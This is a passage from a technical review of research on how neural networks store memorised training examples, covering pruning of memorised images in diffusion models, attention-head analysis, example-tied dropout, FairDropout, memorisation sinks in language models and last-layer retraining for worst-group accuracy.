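| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |

A single adjustment step brought back 73% of the images in the model pruned with NeMo, and neither method had erased most of them.

An adjusted embedding contains many thousands of numbers, so it could itself carry the picture into the model. The researchers could make the model reproduce an arbitrary image it had not memorised by adjusting the embedding for more than 500 steps, but the 50 steps used in the experiment were enough for at most 2% of such images. The pruned models must therefore have kept information that made the memorised images much easier to produce.

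Kowalczuk and colleagues give three further arguments against local storage, which vary in strength.

One experiment on a memorised image started from 100 random embeddings instead of the original prompt. After adjustment, all 100 produced the image, although the embeddings remained far apart. Many different inputs can therefore lead to the same image, but the experiment doesn't show whether the image itself is stored in one place or many.

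They also compared the activity caused by these 100 embeddings, which varied about as much as the activity caused by prompts for 100 different memorised images. However, each neuron's activity in the layers that NeMo examines is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so very different embeddings will cause different activity there. The researchers also found similar variation throughout the image-generating network, which is more informative. They measured it only at the first denoising step, and the activity could become more alike in later steps.

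Finally, they found that the weights selected for removal depended on which embedding they used. With Wanda, the overlap between two selections for the same image was below 60% in most layers. With NeMo, it was about 60% in the first layer, where NeMo finds most of its neurons. It was above 80% in the other layers, but the researchers counted two empty selections as a perfect match, and NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers. The two methods also identified different depths of the network as important, but this is weaker evidence because they search different types of layer and could never have selected the same weights.

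The researchers then tried to remove the images by training all the model's weights to produce similar but different pictures in response to the adjusted embeddings. After this, new adjusted embeddings brought back only 2% of the images, and general image quality was slightly better than before. Training only a small set of added weights didn't work. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that removal has to involve the whole model. Their results show that changing the whole model can work, but they don't rule out that a smaller change could work too.

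### The attention-head result

A later study again points to a few parts of the network. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, compared how each cross-attention head behaves with and without the prompt. For each head, they computed

score = 1 − cos(*A*ᶜ, *A*ᵘ)

where *A*ᶜ is the head's attention map with the prompt and *A*ᵘ is its map without it. A high score means that the prompt strongly changes where the head directs its attention. For memorised prompts, a few heads in the first four of the 16 layers had unusually high scores. For ordinary prompts, the scores were more even.

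Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in a layer reduced copying the most. Weakening three random heads reduced it moderately, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect. The researchers also developed a gentler method, which removes only the part of a head's output that the prompt changes. The table shows the results of applying this method to different groups of layers in Stable Diffusion v1.4.

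| Layers changed | Similarity to training image | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| First four | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Last twelve | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| All sixteen | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Changing the first four layers reduced copying the most, with the least harm to how well the images matched the prompt. But changing only the other twelve layers also prevented much of the copying, so it can be interrupted outside the early layers, though less efficiently.

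Lian and colleagues also compared the attention heads they selected with the neurons found by NeMo. The heads contained 61.40% of those neurons overall and 77.14% of those in the first four layers. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has eight heads in each cross-attention layer, so three heads chosen at random would contain 37.5% of a layer's neurons on average. The overlap in the early layers is about twice this baseline, which suggests that the two methods detect some of the same activity.

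The two results differ greatly in scale, however. Three heads in each of four layers contain 720 of the neurons that NeMo searches, while NeMo found a median of four neurons for an exact copy. "A few attention heads" can therefore mean more than a third of the neurons in the relevant layers. That is concentrated compared with the whole network, but much less so than four neurons.

Lian and colleagues suggest that the early layers act as a bottleneck, where the prompt sets the overall subject and layout before later layers fill in the picture. If so, their results are compatible with those of Kowalczuk and colleagues, because a prompt could start the copying through a few early heads even if the information needed to draw the image were spread throughout the network. Both *Finding NeMo* and the attention-head study mainly measure what happens with the original prompts. Applying the adjusted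 embeddings to a model with the heads suppressed would show whether other inputs can get around that suppression too.

### Blocking a route or removing the content

The dispute over copied images comes partly from using "memorised" for both the stored content and the route by which a particular input leads to it. If removing a unit stops the original prompt from producing an image, the unit was part of the route. This test can't show whether the unit also held some of the content.

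A better test of removal is whether the content is still easier to recover than from a model that never learned it. Kowalczuk and colleagues came close to this by comparing images the model had memorised with ones it had not. Without such a comparison, recovery may fail only because the search was too weak, or succeed because the search itself supplied the content.

The same ambiguity affects the experiments on classifiers. Maini et al. flipped memorised labels by removing a few units, but those labels usually survived when a whole layer was retrained, so removing the units may have blocked access to the memories without erasing them. You et al. measured only the immediate effect of removing critical units. They could test for surviving memories by briefly retraining the damaged network without the affected minority photographs, then checking whether its accuracy on those photographs rose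 faster than that of a network that had never seen them.

Yet recovering content after removing neurons doesn't prove that the content was spread widely. A network could store an image in ten units near its output and have 100 neurons near its input that can each activate those ten. Removing one input neuron would block one prompt, but an adjusted embedding could still activate the ten units through another. Embeddings that used different input neurons would cause different activity in the early layers, so a search based on that activity would select different neurons each time, even though the image was always stored in the same ten units.

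To show that content is stored in a few units, researchers would have to find a small set of units whose removal defeats every method they can find of recovering the content, while leaving other abilities intact. Kowalczuk and colleagues came nearest to this when they increased the share of weights removed by Wanda from 1% to 10%. The adjusted embeddings could then no longer recover the images, but the model also became much worse at generating other images. For NeMo, they repeatedly searched for new embeddings and removed the neurons that each one relied on, but they could still recover the images.

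## Training methods that confine or spread memorisation

Ablation experiments study memories where ordinary training has put them. An experimenter can instead change the training to control where the network memorises, then measure accuracy on new minority examples. If that accuracy is poor because only a few units hold the minority training examples, spreading the same memories over more units should raise it, and packing them into fewer should lower it.

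None of the main methods changes only how confined memories are. FairDropout pushes memories into reserved units and then deletes them. You et al. discourage the network from relying on its most influential units. Last-layer retraining replaces the final layer and leaves nearly every unit unchanged. All three have raised worst-group accuracy, although FairDropout makes memories more confined and You et al.'s method should make them less confined.

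### Reserving units for individual examples

FairDropout builds on example-tied dropout, which Maini and colleagues developed after their search for critical units. Ordinary dropout makes a new selection of units at every step, so no unit consistently accompanies any one example. Example-tied dropout makes the selection permanent:

1. In each layer, a fixed fraction of the units, *p*_gen, stays on for every example. These are the shared units.
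2. Each training example also gets a small fixed selection of the remaining units, with a size set by *p*_mem. These reserved units switch on only for the examples they belong to.
3. At test time, all the reserved units are off.

The shared units should learn whatever helps many examples, while details that help only one collect in the units reserved for it. The researchers tried this on a ResNet-9, again with 10% of the labels wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after they switched off the reserved units. For mislabelled examples, it counts how often the network gave the wrong label it had learned. (SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.)

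| Dataset | Clean training examples | Mislabelled training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The shared units kept almost nothing of the wrong labels, since the remaining 3.1% on CIFAR-10 is close to what a network would score if it had never been trained on them. With the reserved units off, the network misclassifies 17.3% of new photographs. A randomly chosen wrong label would match such an error one time in nine, which gives a chance score of 1.9%. The same calculation gives 0.1% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN, which are also close to the measured values.

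The drop of 9.1 percentage points in accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 examples corresponds to about 4,100 photographs. Most of them were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset, so deleting the reserved units removed memories of some atypical examples along with the wrong labels. Average test accuracy still rose, but accuracy on rare kinds of photograph may have fallen, as the long-tail argument predicts.

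The separation was less complete for clean examples. After the deletion, the network was still 8.1 points more accurate on clean training photographs than on new ones, down from 20.6 points. The shared units had probably memorised some of the clean photographs too.

### Confinement by design

These results don't show that ordinary networks keep memories in a few units. The reserved units made up 60–70% of each layer (the paper gives *p*_gen for the CIFAR-10 result as 0.4 in one place and 0.3 in another). Thousands of photographs also had to share each reserved channel, because there were 50,000 photographs and at most a few hundred channels in a layer, so only the combination of reserved channels was specific to one photograph.

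Example-tied dropout shows that a network can store wrong labels apart from its general features. Because the method itself directs these memories to particular units, the result does not show that standard training separates the two.

Maini and colleagues trained two comparison networks without reserved units, one with ordinary dropout and another with only 40% of the usual weights. Both learned more than 99% of the wrong labels. This suggests that units shared by all examples can memorise, but when a network has reserved units, memorisation seems to happen mostly there. A little still remains in the shared units. When the researchers raised the fraction of shared units from 10% to 60%, with *p*_mem at 0.2, the proportion of wrong labels the network still reproduced after they deleted the reserved units rose from 2.8% to 6.9%.

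### FairDropout and minority groups

FairDropout (Nanfack and Belilovsky) applies the same idea to correctly labelled minority examples, but reserves units at one point in the network instead of in every layer. In a layer with *H* units, all examples share *p*_gen *H* of them, and each example gets a random fraction *p*_mem of the other (1 − *p*_gen)*H*. The method is called "fair" because every example gets the same number of reserved units.

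In a first test on CelebA, they set both fractions to 0.2, so each photograph used 20% of the channels in that layer as shared units and another 16% as reserved ones. Worst-group test accuracy levelled off at around 45% with the reserved units on, much as in standard training, and at around 80% with them off. Both figures come from the same trained network, so differences in the training data can't explain the gap.

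A new photograph has no reserved units of its own. If all the reserved units were on in the 45% condition, the layer had nearly three times as many active channels as it ever had during training, which could reduce accuracy by itself. This is less of a concern because standard training, which has no such mismatch, gave a similar result.

This test counts somewhat against the idea that minority accuracy is poor because too few units hold the minority examples. Blond men had as many reserved units as everyone else, yet accuracy on new blond men was as poor as usual until those units were turned off. The network could still have used only a few of the units reserved for blond men, since the method fixes how many are available, not how many are used. The test also compares accuracy with the memories present and absent, rather than comparing concentrated memories with spread-out ones.

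The shared units did well without the reserved units, which also complicates the account by Bayat and colleagues. In that account, memorising an example removes the error from which the network would otherwise learn something better, so memorisation in the reserved units should have limited what the shared units learned. The memorised details may instead do some of their damage directly, by influencing predictions on new photographs.

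Nanfack and Belilovsky then tested the method on five datasets. In MetaShift, the task is to tell whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the spurious feature is whether the background is indoors or outdoors. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how one sentence relates to another, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays, grouped by race and gender.

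| Dataset | Standard training | FairDropout | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 77.8% | 8.7 |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 75.6% | 18.0 |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 85.9% | 3.8 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 70.3% | 3.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 70.6% | 2.0 |

The table above shows worst-group accuracies. Its first two baselines come from *Change is Hard*, a benchmark by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023). The FairDropout paper swaps them, giving 57.6% for Waterbirds and 69.1% for CelebA, which makes the gain look larger on Waterbirds and smaller on CelebA.

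Worst-group accuracy rose on every dataset, but methods that don't control where information is stored did about as well on CelebA and Waterbirds. On CelebA, showing the network blond and non-blond people equally often gave 74.1%. On Waterbirds, Mixup, which blends pairs of training photographs, gave 77.5%. The CelebA comparison matters most because only 15% of the training photographs show blond people. Deleting units might therefore help blond men simply by making the network more likely to predict "blond", as lowering the cut-off for that prediction would.

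The gain also depends heavily on keeping the shared fraction of units small. With *p*_mem at 0.1, raising that fraction from 20% to 50% lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 71.7% to 56.1%, slightly below standard training. On MIMIC-CXR, all three settings in the same check scored below standard training. A small shared part might help for reasons unrelated to deleting memories, since Sagawa and colleagues found that smaller networks could do better on the worst group. Training a network with only the shared channels would test this.

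### Matching a copy without its critical units

You and colleagues took a different approach. Instead of giving memories somewhere to go, they trained the network to produce the same features with or without its most influential units. After 40 passes of standard training, they fine-tuned the network for 20 more. Each fine-tuning pass works as follows:

1. Copy the network and set the top 0.01% of its units (about three channels in a ResNet-50) to zero, choosing them by weight size or gradient.
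2. Alter each photograph in two random ways, for example by cropping or rotating it. Give one version to the full network and the other to the damaged copy.
3. Train the network so that the two sets of features match each other, but differ from the features of other photographs, while it also learns the correct labels.

The two losses are

L_match = −log [ exp(sim(**r**, **r**ₚ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(**r**, **r**ₖ)/τ) ]

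L_total = L_match + λ L_label

where **r** contains the full network's features for one version of a photograph, **r**ₚ contains the damaged copy's features for the other version, and the **r**ₖ come from other photographs. Sim is cosine similarity, τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar photographs from dissimilar ones, and λ sets the weight of the labels. L_label is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct label.

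If removing three units leaves the features unchanged, the network does not depend on those units. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over ten random seeds. ViT-Small is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

| Network and data | Standard training | Units chosen by gradient | Units chosen by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
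| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

You et al. take the improvement as support for their view that memorisation in critical units causes poor minority accuracy. This inference requires the improvement to come from the critical units, but fine-tuning also adds new random alterations of the photographs, a loss that compares photographs with one another, and a different loss for the labels. You et al. also say that it implicitly gives more weight to difficult examples. Giving minority examples more weight could improve accuracy on them however many units store them.

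Their tests of the settings on Waterbirds show how much these other choices matter.

| Change from the main settings | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.9% |
| Usual cross-entropy loss for the labels | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuning starts after 30 passes | 65.9% |
| Starts after 50 passes | 73.7% |
| Starts after 60 passes | 76.2% |
| Fine-tuning lasts 10 passes | 55.0% |
| Lasts 30 passes | 80.9% |
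| Label weight λ of 0.01 instead of 0.2 | 65.3% |
| Label weight λ of 10 | 60.0% |

Using the usual label loss removes more than half of the gain, and fine-tuning for only ten passes leaves the network worse than standard training does. Starting at pass 30 gives a weak result, which You et al. attribute to standard training not having converged by then. Scores varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points at the main settings, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The main settings gave the best or joint-best score in every comparison. If the researchers chose those settings using these scores, which the article says come from the test set, 80.9% is somewhat optimistic.

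They didn't test a copy with randomly chosen units removed, or an intact copy. The intact copy is the more basic control because it would keep the random alterations and both losses but have no units removed. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 16.9-point gain comes from removing units.

The closest evidence comes from removing more units. With units chosen by weight size, removing 0.1% of them (about 27 channels) gave 79.9%, removing 1% gave 69.0% and removing 10% (about 2,700) gave 73.8%. All three beat standard training. The larger sets include the original critical units, so they aren't a random control, but it isn't obvious why a method aimed at three special channels would work this well when it removes 2,700.

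The article also does not report repeating the ablation experiment on the fine-tuned network. Heat maps suggest that the network attends more to the bird and less to the background after fine-tuning, but this could happen even if it stores examples the same way. To connect the method to storage, the researchers would have to show that removing critical units harms the minority less after fine-tuning, at similar margins, and that the networks with the largest reduction in harm also improve the most.

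### Baselines that differ as much as the methods do

On CelebA, the best result from this fine-tuning is 57.8% on new images of blond men. That is about the same as the 57.6% that a ResNet-50 with standard training scores in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

Part of the difference comes from tuning. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method before comparing the methods. Standard training reached only 47.0% in the work by You and colleagues, about 45% in the FairDropout experiment and 41.1% in the work by Sagawa and colleagues. The highest and lowest baselines differ by more than 16 points, although all come from standard training on the same data.

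Results also depend on when training stops. Yang and colleagues compared ways of using held-out data to choose which version of the network to keep. On CelebA, choosing the version with the best average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 18.6 points below the best possible choice. The gap was only 5.0 points when they chose by accuracy on the worst label. You et al. chose by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the held-out photographs. FairDropout's settings were chosen without such labels, so its 77.8% on Waterbirds isn't directly comparable with the 80.9% above.

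The gains within each study can still be real. But ordinary tuning can change worst-group accuracy by ten points, so a gain of that size is weak evidence for any particular theory of how networks store examples.

### Memorisation sinks in language models

The same approach has produced evidence about why memories are hard to remove after ordinary training. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained language models with about 344 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They showed each model 20,000 stories once and another 100 stories 128 times each. They repeated the 100 stories unchanged in one version of the experiment and attached strings of random tokens, called canaries, to them in the other.

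They then used two of the search methods Chang and colleagues had tested to find and remove the neurons behind the repeated text. One method, integrated gradients, worked very well on the canaries but poorly on the natural stories. Both methods harmed the model's general ability more when the repeated text was natural.

This supports part of the storage claim, because the stranger material was easier to separate from the rest. But a canary is far stranger than a minority photograph, which combines familiar features much as a natural story combines familiar words. If the comparison holds, it should be difficult to remove memories of such photographs without also damaging general recognition.

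Ghosal and colleagues explain the difficulty by the same preference for small weights that can make exceptions easy to memorise. Suppose ten features are equally active on a repeated story. Nine are useful for language in general, and one is found only in that story. To raise an output by 1, training could increase the weight on the story-specific feature by 1, which adds 1 to the sum of squared changes. It could also increase all ten weights by 0.1, which adds 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The preference for small weights therefore favours spreading the memory, which mixes it with the general features.

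A real network also has to keep its other predictions right, which limits how freely it can change the general features. The researchers prove that, under particular assumptions, gradient descent on a two-layer linear network doesn't converge to a solution that stores the memory only in private directions. If real networks behave similarly, ordinary training tends to spread this kind of memory.

### Why knowing the location isn't enough

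Ghosal and colleagues tried to confine memorisation by letting repeated stories change only a set of memorisation neurons and all other text change only the rest. The model learned general language less well, because most of its neurons could no longer learn from the repeated stories. Removing the memorisation neurons also made it worse at predicting new stories, and this damage grew as training went on.

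The second result is surprising, because text seen only once had never changed those neurons. But their outputs were still present whenever the model read such text, so the other neurons learned to predict it using those outputs. In an ablation experiment, the memorisation neurons would have appeared important for this text, even though they had learned nothing from it.

Memorisation sinks avoid this by switching on different neurons for different sequences, as example-tied dropout does for photographs. In the main small experiment, 70% of the feed-forward neurons were shared and 30% were sinks. Each sequence switched on the same 30% of the sinks every time it appeared, so its memory could occupy about 9% of the feed-forward neurons, or nearly 9,000 across the model's 24 layers.

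The method relies on general features and the details of individual sequences accumulating differently. Many sequences reinforce general features, so these build up in the shared neurons. Details of one sequence fade from the shared neurons whenever the model trains on other text, but they last longer in the sinks, which are off for most other sequences. Because the sinks already hold these details, the shared neurons relearn less of them each time the sequence repeats.

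After Ghosal and colleagues removed the sinks, the small model predicted new stories about as well as a model from standard training, and better than one trained without the repeats. Its loss on the repeated stories rose to about two thirds of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on web text, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories.

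A substantial part of the memory therefore seems to have stayed in the shared neurons, even though other neurons were set aside for it. Confinement also depended on assigning each repeated sequence the same sinks every time. It still worked with errors in this assignment for 10% of the repetitions, but much less well with errors for half of them. The researchers haven't tested whether a thorough search could recover the stories after the sinks are removed, as Kowalczuk and colleagues did with images.

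### When only the final layer is wrong

A competing explanation for poor minority accuracy, which hardly involves memorisation, is that the network already recognises birds well enough but gives the background too much weight when it combines its features into an answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tests this with deep feature reweighting (DFR). This method trains a network in the standard way, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer to a small dataset in which all the groups are equally common.

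According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the argument for deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that standard training learns each feature well and independently of the others. If so, only the weights on those features need correcting. In a ResNet-50, the retrained last layer reweights 2,048 outputs from the frozen network.

In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 89.0%, well above the results of FairDropout and of fine-tuning against a damaged copy. DFR changes only the last layer, so any memories in the earlier layers remained. If concentrating those memories in a few units had made the network unable to recognise new minority photographs, DFR should not have helped this much.

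The comparison favours DFR in two ways. The new layer learns from extra photographs, and the validation photographs in Waterbirds, like the test photographs, show each kind of bird equally often on land and water. Nanfack and Belilovsky also point out that these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they may have had good features for birds before training on Waterbirds. On CelebA, DFR reached 73.7%, about the same as training with the two hair colours shown equally often.

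DFR doesn't rule out a role for memorising units either. A unit that responds to a detail of one training photograph helps little with the new photographs, so a last layer fitted to them should give it little weight. Replacing the last layer could therefore reduce the influence of some memorising units as well as that of the background. An experimenter could check this by removing the critical units after DFR and seeing whether minority accuracy still changes.

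How well the explanation holds depends on what makes a group difficult. Yang and colleagues balanced the data while the network learned either its features or its last layer. Balancing the data for the last layer improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets with spurious features and 11.9 points on datasets with rare labels. Where an attribute was merely uncommon, it gave no improvement, and balancing the data for the features added only 1.1 points. Waterbirds and CelebA combine rarity with a misleading feature, so success on them is weak evidence about groups that are only rare.

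Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting a new classifier to selected features from every layer, which suggests that earlier layers held useful information missing from the last one.

Combining DFR with FairDropout gives some idea of how much the features themselves matter.

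| Dataset | DFR alone | FairDropout, then DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 73.7% | 77.6% |
| MetaShift | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| MultiNLI | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 67.1% | 70.3% |

On Waterbirds, the dataset You et al. used for most of their work on critical units, changing how the network memorises adds less than one point once the last layer has been retrained. On MultiNLI it adds eight points, and retraining the last layer alone (DFR) does worse than standard training. The last layer seems to account for most of the correctable error on Waterbirds, but on the other datasets the features also need to change.
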